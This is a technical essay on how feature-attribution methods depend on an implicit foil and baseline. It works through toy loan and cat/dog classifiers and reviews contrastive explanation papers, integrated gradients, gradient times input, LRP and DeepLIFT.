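The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes two simpler views. One, inspired by van Fraassen's work, adds only the alternative effect. The other, based on Christopher Hitchcock's work, adds only the alternative cause. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, Hitchcock remarked that philosophers had written a great deal about contrast in both causal claims and explanations, with almost no exchange between the two literatures.

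Weber and De Bal quote a 2005 version of Schaffer's account that allows a set of alternatives for both the cause and the effect. Robert Northcott holds a similar view, but argues in *Causation and contrast classes* that causal claims with such sets are well defined only if all the alternative causes are suitably related to the alternative effects, or none are. Suppose we ask whether setting the switch to local, rather than to either of the other settings, saved the passengers from a derailment. One of the other settings would have derailed the train and the other would not, so the question has no single answer.

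Philosophers disagree about whether causation itself involves contrasts. Lewis thought that we select some causes over others for conversational reasons, and that the ones we leave out are still causes. Schaffer replies that people sometimes deny that the omitted ones are causes at all. If the tennis player John McEnroe was tense and served awkwardly, most people would agree that tension caused him to serve awkwardly but deny that it caused him to serve. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen has argued that contrasts belong in causal explanations but not in claims that one particular event caused another. *A Defense of the Contrastive Theory of Causation* (2015) calls this argument circular. Feature attribution does not depend on who is right, because attributions are meant as explanations and their numbers change with both the alternative output and the reference input.

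An attribution can include both an alternative input and an alternative output. The baseline supplies the alternative input, c*. The target, the quantity that a method divides among the features, can supply the alternative output, e*. The two were hard to separate in the loan example because that model has only one output. Subtracting the passing score of 5 from the applicant's score would not change any attribution, since f − 5 and f differ only by a constant. We could introduce the foil "barely approved" only by choosing a baseline that scored 5. A classifier has a logit for each class, so we can change the foil and the baseline independently.

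In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller distinguishes two questions that differ in whether they specify a reference input as well as an alternative output. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened in a single situation with a hypothetical outcome. Someone who asks why an algorithm classified a picture as a crow rather than a magpie already knows that it shows a bird, so citing the beak and feathers does not help. This question specifies only the alternative outcome, so someone still has to choose a baseline. "Why P but Q?" compares two situations that both occurred, as in "Why did the lender refuse me but approve my neighbour?" Here the neighbour's application is the baseline, and its approval is the alternative outcome. Miller defines an explanation for each question using structural causal models, which represent causes as equations between variables.

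Schaffer has no general procedure for working out c* and e* from the context. Linguists often assume that a conversation has a question under discussion, which supplies one set of alternatives, but a causal claim needs two. Sometimes the question supplies neither. When courtiers wonder whether a king's death is connected to the soup he ate, they may not be considering what else he could have eaten or what else could have happened to him. Specialised settings can provide a standard alternative. Weber and De Bal report that Schaffer argues for lawful conduct as the alternative cause in law. If a speeding driver hits someone, we would then compare speeding with driving at the speed limit, not with staying at home.

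### A classifier with fur and whiskers

Suppose a classifier receives two features of a picture, fur and prominent whiskers, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. It computes three logits:

cat = 3·fur + whiskers

dog = 3·fur − whiskers

car = −2·fur

A picture with both features has logits of 4, 2 and −2, so the model classifies it as a cat. Each logit is a weighted sum, and so is the difference between any two logits. A feature's score is again its weight times the difference between its input and baseline values. The table lists the picture's feature scores for three targets and two baselines, one with neither feature and one with fur only.

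| Target | Fur, baseline (0, 0) | Whiskers, baseline (0, 0) | Fur, baseline (1, 0) | Whiskers, baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat = 3·fur + whiskers | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat minus dog = 2·whiskers | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| cat minus car = 5·fur + whiskers | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the empty baseline, fur scores 3, 0 or 5 depending on the target. It scores 0 for "cat minus dog" because fur raises both logits by the same amount. With the furry baseline, fur scores 0 for every target because the picture and the baseline both have fur. A reader who sees only the 0 cannot tell which reason applies.

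This makes it easy to give a correct answer to the wrong question. Someone who asks why the picture is a cat rather than a dog, but receives the usual attribution for the cat logit with the empty baseline, will think fur matters three times as much as whiskers, when only whiskers separate cats from dogs in this model. Switching to the furry baseline would hide the mistake by giving fur a score of 0. But fur would still score 0 with that baseline when someone asks why the picture is a cat rather than a car, even though fur is the main reason the model separates those two.

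The comparison with Schaffer's account is inexact because his test requires that c* would have led to e*, whereas a baseline does not have to produce the foil. No combination of the two features in this model gives "dog" the highest logit, and with either baseline, cat and dog are tied. The score of 2 for whiskers therefore explains how cat's lead over dog grew from 0 to 2, but not a change in classification from dog to cat.

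### Logits, differences and probabilities

Attribution software often explains the logit of the predicted class. This is a questionable default because a single logit has no fixed meaning. A classifier converts its logits z into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If we add the same function g(x) to every logit, the top and bottom of this fraction both gain a factor of exp(g(x)), which cancels. Every probability stays the same for every input. In the example, subtracting 3·fur from each logit gives

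cat = whiskers, dog = −whiskers, car = −5·fur.

This model still assigns a probability of 87.9% to cat, 11.9% to dog and 0.2% to car. But with the empty baseline, fur's score for the cat logit has fallen from 3 to 0. If we had added 2·fur instead, the score would have been 5. We could give fur any score by choosing g, without changing a single prediction. The choice of g doesn't affect the logit differences, because g cancels when we subtract one logit from another. "Cat minus dog" is 2·whiskers in all three versions of the model.

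Any actual model has one particular set of logits, and an attribution for a single logit describes that logit correctly. However, the attribution may largely explain g, which affects neither the prediction nor the probabilities.

A better defence comes from how people train classifiers. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability. With this objective, each step of plain gradient descent changes the output weights of the different classes by amounts that add up to zero. If those weights start small, the sum of the logits therefore tends to stay small. When the logits sum to exactly zero, each one equals its average difference from all the logits, itself included. In the toy model, subtracting the mean logit turns the cat logit into 5/3·fur + whiskers, which is the average of 0, "cat minus dog" and "cat minus car". A single logit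 in such a model therefore does contrast its class with the others, but it gives every class the same weight, however implausible that class is for the picture.

Using a probability as the target also removes the arbitrary function g. It brings in foils as well, which we can see by taking the gradient. The logarithm of p for class a is zₐ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its rate of change with feature i is the rate for zₐ minus the average of the rates for all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Because the probabilities sum to 1, we can collect the terms into differences and multiply by pₐ to return from the logarithm to the probability:

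∂pₐ/∂xᵢ = pₐ · Σₖ pₖ · ∂(zₐ − zₖ)/∂xᵢ

The gradient of a class probability is therefore a weighted sum of contrasts with the other classes, with weights that come from the model's probabilities. For the picture with fur and whiskers, dog has about 98% of the probability that does not go to cat. The gradient of cat's probability is 0.211 for whiskers and only 0.010 for fur, close to what we would get by choosing dog as the foil. But nobody chose that foil, and the gradient would be a poor explanation for a user who wanted to know why the picture is not a car.

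With integrated gradients, the foil can also change along the line from the baseline to the input. At the empty baseline, all three classes have a probability of one third, so car counts as much as dog, but near the input car hardly counts. Over the whole line, fur scores 0.192 and whiskers 0.353, which together make up the rise in cat's probability from 0.333 to 0.879. Most of fur's score comes from the part of the line near the baseline, where car still has a substantial probability.

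### Methods with a stated foil

In language processing, two papers did much to introduce explicit foils. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that the last layer of a classifier is usually linear. Each class has a weight vector w, and its logit is the dot product of w and the network's internal representation h of the text. The logit of the fact P minus that of the foil Q is (w_P − w_Q)·h, so only the part of h along w_P − w_Q affects the choice between them. The method keeps only that part. It then masks a word, or removes a concept from the representation, and measures the change in the probability of P, calculated with P and Q as the only options.

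Jacovi and colleagues applied this to a RoBERTa language model that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Researchers already knew that such models treat shared words as evidence of entailment. When Jacovi and colleagues removed information about shared words, the relative probability of entailment fell by 0.433 with neutral as the foil, but by only 0.006 with contradiction as the foil. Shared words therefore helped the model choose entailment over neutral but had almost no effect on the choice between entailment and contradiction.

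In most of these tests the researchers specify the foil, while the alternative input is a default, such as a masked word or a representation without the concept. In the negation test they chose both, and two of them added a negation by hand to 90 sentences the model had labelled as entailment and 90 it had labelled as neutral. The negation raised the relative probability of contradiction by 0.195 against entailment and by 0.051 against neutral.

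Jacovi and colleagues also found that when the model misclassified an example, an ordinary explanation usually highlighted the same words as one of the contrastive explanations, most often the one with the correct label as the foil. They suggest that ordinary explanations may contain an unstated foil, and warn that readers may assume a different one.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, studied models that predict the next word. Such a model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and the choice depends on many properties of a token, including its tense, number and meaning. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction, which helps to explain why the next word ends in "-ing". That doesn't explain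 why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking", which have the same ending. Contrastive explanations show that "dog" is important when the foil is "crying" and "stop" is important when it is "walking".

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods to explain the difference between the predicted token's output and the foil's output, instead of the predicted token's output alone. The first method measures the size of the gradient for each input token, the second multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), and the third erases the token and measures how the output difference changes. The user states the foil in all three, but the alternative input is still a default, which for erasure is an embedding of zeros.

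To test the explanations, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong, so a good explanation of that choice should highlight it. They wrote rules to identify such words for 12 types of sentence, and compared the results with explanations of predictions by GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). On average, contrastive explanations matched the rules better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction. In a separate study, contrastive explanations also helped people predict which of two words the model would choose.

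The grammar test favours contrastive methods because only they are given the foil, the alternative output that isolates the grammatical rule. An ordinary explanation that highlights other words may correctly identify why the model predicted "themselves" rather than any of thousands of other tokens. The test is still good evidence that a foil helps when the person asking has one in mind.

With images, the choice of foil often makes no visible difference. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) worked with models that sort pictures into 1,000 classes. They calculated heatmaps for one picture of a bull-mastiff, using each of the other 999 classes as the foil. Most of the maps were the same. The dog's face distinguishes it equally well from a golf ball and from a minibus. When the foil was a boxer, a similar breed, the map highlighted the snout.

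Prabhushankar and colleagues calculate the gradient of the training loss as if the foil were the correct answer, rather than subtracting logits, and pass it to Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method. The result is still closely related to a logit difference. By the same algebra as above, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for foil Q is Σₖ pₖ · ∂(zₖ − z_Q)/∂xᵢ. If the model is almost certain of P, this is nearly the gradient of P's logit minus Q's. If Q is the predicted class itself, the sum contains only the other classes' contrasts with it, so the map should show evidence against the prediction. When the model classified a picture of a dog and a cat as a bull-mastiff, the map with bull-mastiff as Q highlighted the cat.

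*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) combines a logit difference with integrated gradients. Its features are visual concepts rather than pixels, and an algorithm extracts ten of them for each class from the network's internal activations. The paper states the foil, but its baseline is a default in which every concept is absent. A concept's score is the sum of how much it raises the target's logit and how much it lowers the foil's. In the toy model, fur would get +3 for raising cat and −3 for also raising dog, a total of 0, while whiskers would get +1 for raising cat and +1 for lowering dog. The two parts of fur's score show that it matters to both classes, which can't be seen from the total alone.

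In a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, several concepts strongly raised the logits of both breeds, so their effects partly cancelled out when the two were compared. One concept that would ordinarily count as evidence for "beagle" favoured "foxhound" in this comparison. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

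They then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes, which changed the difference between the two logits more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary importance scores was clearest for concepts that favour the foil. This is expected, because an ordinary score for "beagle" contains no information about foxhounds.

### Do people give different explanations when they have a foil?

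Researchers often justify contrastive methods by saying that people explain things contrastively. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested this with 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Some annotators marked the words that answered a question such as "Why is this person described as a nurse?", while others marked the words that answered "Why is this person described as a nurse rather than a physician?" Three people annotated each biography in each condition. Eberle and colleagues compared the marked words with ordinary and contrastive explanations from nine models, three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. For the contrastive explanations, they used the predicted class's logit minus the foil's.

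The foil affected what people marked. They chose about four words on average when the question had a foil and eight when it did not. In a surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question, presumably because a medical degree does not distinguish a surgeon from other doctors. But annotators agreed about as well across the two conditions as within each one. The models' contrastive and non-contrastive explanations also matched human choices about equally well, with agreement scores that differed by at most 0.06 across the base-sized models. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

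This is a useful check on a common claim, but it does not show that people who answered the plain question had no foil in mind. They may, for example, have compared a nurse with other people in general, which would explain why they marked more words. Eberle and colleagues also point out that highlighted words show how people justify a label they were given, not how they would have reached it.

The models' explanations may be similar for a simpler reason. In two sentiment-analysis tasks, ordinary and contrastive explanations agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 on film reviews. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, the ordinary explanation already takes the other class into account. The argument about training supports this, because if two logits always add up to roughly zero, subtracting the second from the first roughly doubles the first. With five medical occupations,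 a single logit is roughly an average contrast with the other four, so much of the evidence that all five share, such as "medical", should already have cancelled out. Words such as "dental" also point to one occupation so clearly that they would rank highly whatever the foil. A next-word predictor has tens of thousands of alternatives, most of them nothing like the foil, so stating the foil should make a larger difference, as Yin and Neubig found.

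### A stated baseline without a stated foil

Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, call their method "contrastive" although it does not take a foil. It explains how models classify microscope slides of tissue, which the software divides into many small patches. For a slide with a tumour, the baseline consists of patches from 30 slides without one, so the input contrast is explicit. The target is the squared distance between the model's logits for the slide and for the baseline, which is the sum of the squared changes in all the logits.

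In the toy model with the empty baseline, the squared distance is (3·fur + whiskers)² + (3·fur − whiskers)² + (2·fur)², which simplifies to 22·fur² + 2·whiskers², so fur scores 22 and whiskers 2. Without a foil, fur gets most of the credit because it changes all three logits, although it does nothing to separate cats from dogs. The arbitrary function g affects this target too. If we subtract 3·fur from every logit, the probabilities stay the same but fur's score falls to 1. Squaring also removes the direction of each change, so a feature can get a high positive score by moving the model away from the class it predicted.

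These problems matter less with two classes. A slide either has a tumour or does not, so there is only one possible foil, and if the two logits mirror each other, the squared distance depends only on their difference. Vu and colleagues tested the method by starting with patches from slides of the opposite class. They replaced these with patches from the real slide in order of importance and recorded how soon the model predicted the correct label. On breast-cancer slides, their method scored 0.950 with one classifier, compared with 0.891 for ordinary integrated gradients. With another classifier, the scores were 0.965 and 0.962, a negligible difference given how much scores varied between slides. On slides of one type of lung cancer, the gap with the first classifier was much larger, with scores of 0.603 and 0.396. Ordinary integrated gradients used the same baselines in these comparisons,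 so the gains came from the change of target.

Vu and colleagues also used slides of three types of kidney cancer, where "the opposite class" could mean either of the other two. A pathologist who wants to know why the model chose clear cell carcinoma rather than papillary carcinoma would need a target that leaves out the third type, such as the clear cell logit minus the papillary logit. She would also need to choose a baseline, which could come from papillary slides, healthy tissue or somewhere else.

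## What a gradient compares the input with

Vu and colleagues had to choose which slides to use as their baseline. Many popular attribution methods don't require this choice. The user supplies a model and a single picture, and the software produces a heatmap. Most of these methods still make a definite but unstated comparison, which we can work out from their formulas.

A plain gradient compares the input with its immediate neighbours. For the loan applicant, it gives the effect of a little more income (2 per unit) or a little more debt (−3 per unit). It covers small changes in every direction without singling one out. It also provides no definite foil, since the lender would refuse all of this applicant's near neighbours too. To work out from the gradient what would get the applicant approved, we have to assume that the rates stay the same further away, which is true of the lender's weighted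 sum but not of most neural networks.

Some heatmaps show the square of each rate instead. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) shows that this amounts to comparing the input with one particular neighbour, reached by a tiny step in the direction that lowers the output fastest. In the loan example, such a step leads to an applicant with income 3.98 and debt 2.03, who scores 1.87 instead of 2. Splitting the difference of 0.13 in proportion to the squared rates, 4 and 9, gives 0.04 to income and 0.09 to debt, and leaves the other 1.87 unexplained.

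A gradient can also rank features differently from a list of contributions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor whose capital after ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produced $105,000 of the final $115,000. The $105,000 measures what a past investment produced, and it assumes a comparison with having invested nothing.

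### Gradient times input

The investor's contributions are an example of gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's rate by its value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, observed that this can make heatmaps much clearer than the gradient alone, and that the product estimates the effect of setting the input to zero. To see why, we can use the gradient at x to estimate the output at some other input x':

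f(x') ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (x'ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If x' is the all-zero input, this becomes

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Each term on the right is one feature's score, so the baseline is the all-zero input even though the user never supplied one. In the loan example, the scores are +8 and −6, the same as in the comparison with the all-zero applicant.

The estimate is exact if the model is a weighted sum, with or without an added constant. It is also exact for ReLU networks without bias terms. Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron usually adds a constant, called a bias term, to its weighted sum before applying ReLU. Without bias terms, scaling the input down toward zero scales every weighted sum in the network by the same factor, so none changes sign. The gradient is therefore the same all along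 the line from zero to the input. Since the output at zero is 0, the scores add up to exactly f(x).

Even then, a feature's score may not equal the effect of removing that feature. Take f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the input (2, 1), where the output is 1. The scores are 2 and −1, which add up to the output, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input and several related methods match the effect of removing every group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

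When features multiply each other, the total can be wrong as well. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), both rates are 1, so each feature scores 1 and the total is 2, although the output rises by only 1 from its value at zero. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, trace such errors to the terms that a method leaves out. They write the difference in output between the input and a baseline as a Taylor series, with terms for each feature's rate, each feature's curvature, and interactions between features. Gradient times input keeps only the rate terms. In this example, the two rate terms count the product twice, and the missing interaction term would subtract the extra 1.

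### A gradient of zero

The estimate can also miss a feature entirely. Suppose a lender awards up to one point for time in the current job, using f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the number of years. The award rises steadily during the first year and then stays at 1. An applicant with two years in the job gets f(2) = 1, while someone who has just started gets f(0) = 0, so time in the job accounts for one point. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input is also 0.

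| Rate used to estimate f(2) − f(0) | Rate | Rate × 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the applicant, x = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the baseline, x = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average gradient between them | 1/2 | 1 |

Only the average gives the right answer, and integrated gradients uses it. The gradient of 0 correctly describes applicants close to this one, since another month in the job would not change the award, but multiplying it by 2 does not give the job's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that flat regions like this are common. A ReLU neuron that is switched off has a gradient of zero, and the gates that control memory in some language models are nearly flat at high and low inputs, even though those inputs can matter a lot.

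### What zero stands for

What "the all-zero input" represents depends on how the data are encoded. Suppose the lender's software first subtracts the average income of 5 and the average debt of 1, a routine step called centring. Our applicant's income becomes −1 and their debt becomes 1. The lender adjusts the formula to 2·income − 3·debt + 7, so every applicant gets the same score and the same lending decision as before. Zero now means the average applicant, so gradient times input compares our applicant with the average one, giving attributions of −2 for income and −3 for debt.

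If an image is encoded from 0 for black to 1 for white, zero is black. After centring on the training data, zero is the average training image. Ancona and colleagues coded the background of handwritten digits as −1 and the strokes as 1, which made zero a mid-grey. If the background were coded as 0 instead, gradient times input would always give it a score of 0, however much the model relied on a gap between strokes. According to Deng and colleagues, any method with a black baseline has the same bias, favouring white pixels and neglecting black ones even when the object is black.

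In scientific data, zero may not correspond to anything real. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that the Lorenz-63 system, in its original coordinates, never visits the all-zero state in its long-run behaviour. After standardisation, zero is the mean state, which may be unrealistic too.

A further problem with DNA models is that their behaviour on real sequences does not determine f(0). These models usually represent each position by four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three, so an all-zero position contains no letter. Suppose we add the same amount to a first-layer neuron's four weights for one position and subtract it from the neuron's bias. The neuron responds to every real sequence as before, because each has exactly one letter there, but its response to the all-zero input changes. Shrikumar and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making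 the four weights at each position average zero. The first layer then responds to an all-zero position as it would, on average, to the four letters.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the dependence on encoding. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 98.3% accuracy. The input pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0.

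The second network needed no training. If a neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, and m is the shift in the input, replacing b with b − w·m cancels the shift:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Everything after the first layer is the same in both networks, so they give identical outputs and gradients for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore produce identical heatmaps, a requirement they call input invariance.

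Plain gradients passed this test, and so did two variants that depend only on the network's weights or on patterns learned from the data. Gradient times input failed because it multiplies each rate by the input value, which the shift changes. Kindermans and colleagues also tried two other shifts, a checkered pattern and a drawing of a cat. The table shows which heatmaps changed.

| Method | Subtract 1 | Add a checkered pattern | Add a cat |
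|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, every pixel at the data's minimum | Same | Changed | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same | Same |

PatternAttribution's reference comes from how inputs and neurons vary together across the data, which a constant shift does not affect. For the cat, the shift was calculated to make gradient times input reproduce the drawing on a chosen digit, and it was limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Every method in the table except PatternAttribution then showed a cat as part of the explanation for the digit.

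The baselines explain why the two heatmaps disagree, at least for gradient times input. An input of zeros is a black picture for the first network and a white one for the second. The first heatmap therefore estimates how the output for the digit differs from the output for a black picture, while the second uses a white picture, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Kindermans and colleagues instead conclude that the methods that failed can attribute incorrectly.

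The same reasoning explains the two rows on integrated gradients. When the shift is −1, the rule "every pixel at the data's minimum" gives the black picture for both networks. When the shift is a checkered pattern, the second network's counterpart of the black picture is the pattern itself, but the rule gives a uniform image. With the pattern as its baseline, the second network's heatmap would have matched the first's. So the experiment is good evidence against defining a baseline by a number, such as zero, without saying what that number represents. It does not show that the scores are wrong for the baseline actually used.

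Whoever controls the encoding can alter an explanation without altering any prediction, which is still worrying. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would notice a cat in a heatmap but might miss similar manipulation in audio or text. Normalising the data could undo these particular shifts, though they do not expect it to protect against every transformation.

### Reference points inside the network

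Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also has a hidden baseline of zero, which is why it failed the tests above. The procedure does not seem to involve a baseline. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, and each neuron divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network, with bias terms counted in the sums, the basic version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it has the same baseline. Each neuron's activation appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so it cancels. This leaves the products of the weights along each active path, which together make up the gradient, multiplied by the input.

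Ancona and colleagues extended this result to other activation functions. If φ is the function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum z, basic LRP replaces the slope of φ with the ratio φ(z)/z, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (z, φ(z)). For ReLU the two are equal. For the sigmoid, which returns 0.5 at z = 0, the ratio becomes very large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the method no longer produced meaningful attributions.

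Other versions of LRP divide the score differently, and this changes the reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a popular rule that passes back only positive contributions. Someone who picks this rule for a cleaner heatmap also gets a different reference for each neuron, which reduces the inputs that raised the neuron's activation and leaves those that lowered it unchanged. As a result, evidence against the prediction never gets a score. On the Lorenz system, the basic rule's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, compared with 0.68 when one layer used the positive-only rule.

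DeepLIFT makes the baseline explicit by having the user supply a reference input. The method records how strongly each neuron responds to the reference. It then replaces each neuron's slope with the change in the neuron's output, from the reference to the actual input, divided by the change in its weighted sum. In the job example with a reference of 0, the weighted sum 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a ratio of 1/2. Two years in the job therefore gets the correct score, 2·1/2 = 1.

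Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the same scores as basic LRP if the network has no bias terms and every activation function returns zero at zero. In a ReLU network of this kind, these scores also equal gradient times input. DeepLIFT and gradient times input give different scores in the job example because the model has bias terms. DeepLIFT leaves the choice of reference to the user, and people often use zeros. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes a later version of the method, lists how to compute a good reference from data as an open question.

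Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition starts from the output instead. It searches for a root point, an input that makes the output zero while staying as close as possible to the original. For a model that detects buildings, this might be the same photograph with only the building blurred.

We can apply the same idea to the loan. The nearest applicant who scores exactly 5 has an income of about 4.46 and a debt of about 1.31. Relative to this applicant, income accounts for 0.92 of the shortfall of 3 and debt for 2.08. The comparisons with the other two barely approved applicants, one with less debt and one with more income, divided the same gap differently. Which applicant is nearest also depends on the units, which here make a $10,000 change in income count as much as a $10,000 change in debt.

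Finding a root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so deep Taylor decomposition finds one for each neuron. In the first layer, one of its rules moves pixels with positive weights towards black and pixels with negative weights towards white until the neuron's output reaches zero. Different neurons have different weights, so they get different reference pictures. The final heatmap combines all these comparisons, so the software has no single baseline picture to show a user.

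### Is zero the natural baseline?

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that researchers have used gradients for years without noticing the baseline. They observe that integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros reduces to gradient times input if the gradient is taken only at the input. If the gradient is taken only at the baseline instead, the result is the first-order Taylor estimate from zero. These two methods are the first two rows of the table for the job example, where they gave 0 and 2 when the right answer was 1.

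Cui and Fan also think that zero is the natural baseline for images. They say that people who describe a picture implicitly compare it with a completely black one, just as people who state a car's speed implicitly compare it with the road. They add that both people and models understand images through pixel values, for which the implicit reference is 0.

The argument about people is doubtful. A reader of a printed page treats the white paper as the background, but with a black baseline, all the attribution would go to the paper and none to the ink. The argument about models is weaker still, because Kindermans and colleagues built two networks that make identical predictions although zero is black for one and white for the other. Ancona and colleagues give a better reason for choosing zero, that a network's output there is often close to zero for every class, though they call the choice "reasonable,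 although arbitrary". Cui and Fan cannot use this defence, because they hold that the input alone should determine the baseline. They found that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for an all-black picture.

Later in the same paper, Cui and Fan allow the baseline to be any image that suits the user's needs, if we read the scores as explaining the difference between the two outputs. This principle is more convincing than the claim about zero and does not depend on that claim.

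Cui and Fan are also right about a problem with methods that multiply gradients by the activations of an inner layer. These methods implicitly use a baseline in which every activation in that layer is zero, and we may be unable to identify a picture that produces it. Cui and Fan instead use the activations that a black picture produces. They tested this with an object detector on 1,194 photographs, measuring the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference in output that the scores should explain. For class probabilities, the error was 0.98 for an existing one-step method and 0.27 for theirs, which used hundreds of steps on the same layer. They acknowledge that the comparison is not strictly fair because the baselines differ.

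Cui and Fan's criticism applies to gradients that we multiply by something and read as contributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* argues that a plain gradient is "genuinely baseline-free", because it describes how the output responds to small changes rather than dividing up a difference between two outputs. Weather forecasters calculated such sensitivities long before they used neural networks, for example to decide where extra observations would most improve a forecast, which does not require a second weather state. On the Lorenz system, plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with gradient times input and the LRP rules (between −0.08 and 0.02), as we would expect if they measure different things.

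This seems right, and the test with shifted inputs supports it, since a shift changes where zero is but not the gradient. Cui and Fan liken a gradient to a car's acceleration rather than its speed, because acceleration is the same whether we measure it from the road or from another car moving at a steady speed. But a gradient depends on units. If the lender records income in dollars instead of tens of thousands of dollars, the rate for income falls from 2 to 0.0002 while the rate for debt stays at −3. Ranking features by their gradients therefore requires deciding how much income to compare with how much debt.

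## The baseline in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients measures these amounts from a baseline that the user supplies. If our applicant has an income of 4 and the baseline applicant has 5, the method counts a change of −1 in income. The units no longer matter, because recording income in dollars multiplies the change by 10,000 and divides the rate by the same number.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. The score for feature i is

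IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point we take the rate at which the output changes with feature i. The integral averages these rates along the line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's total change.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the output at point α along the line, so that g(0) = f(x') and g(1) = f(x). Each feature moves at a constant rate of xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so the output changes at the rate

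g'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Adding up the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output, f(x) − f(x'). Adding up the right side one feature at a time gives the features' scores. The scores therefore sum to f(x) − f(x') whichever baseline we choose.

Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up. For f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the total should be 1. With their spacing, 4 points give a total of 1.25, 20 give 1.05 and 100 give 1.01. This check can show that we used too few points, but not that we chose a bad baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

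### A baseline that stands for absence

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by how people assign blame. They say that when we blame something on a cause, we implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. They think most networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for an object recognition network.

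"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline whose output is close to zero. The scores then add up to roughly f(x), so we can read them as shares of the output. For example, in a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a particular target, the paper reports that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages are convenient, but they make it easy to forget that the method compared the molecule with a baseline.

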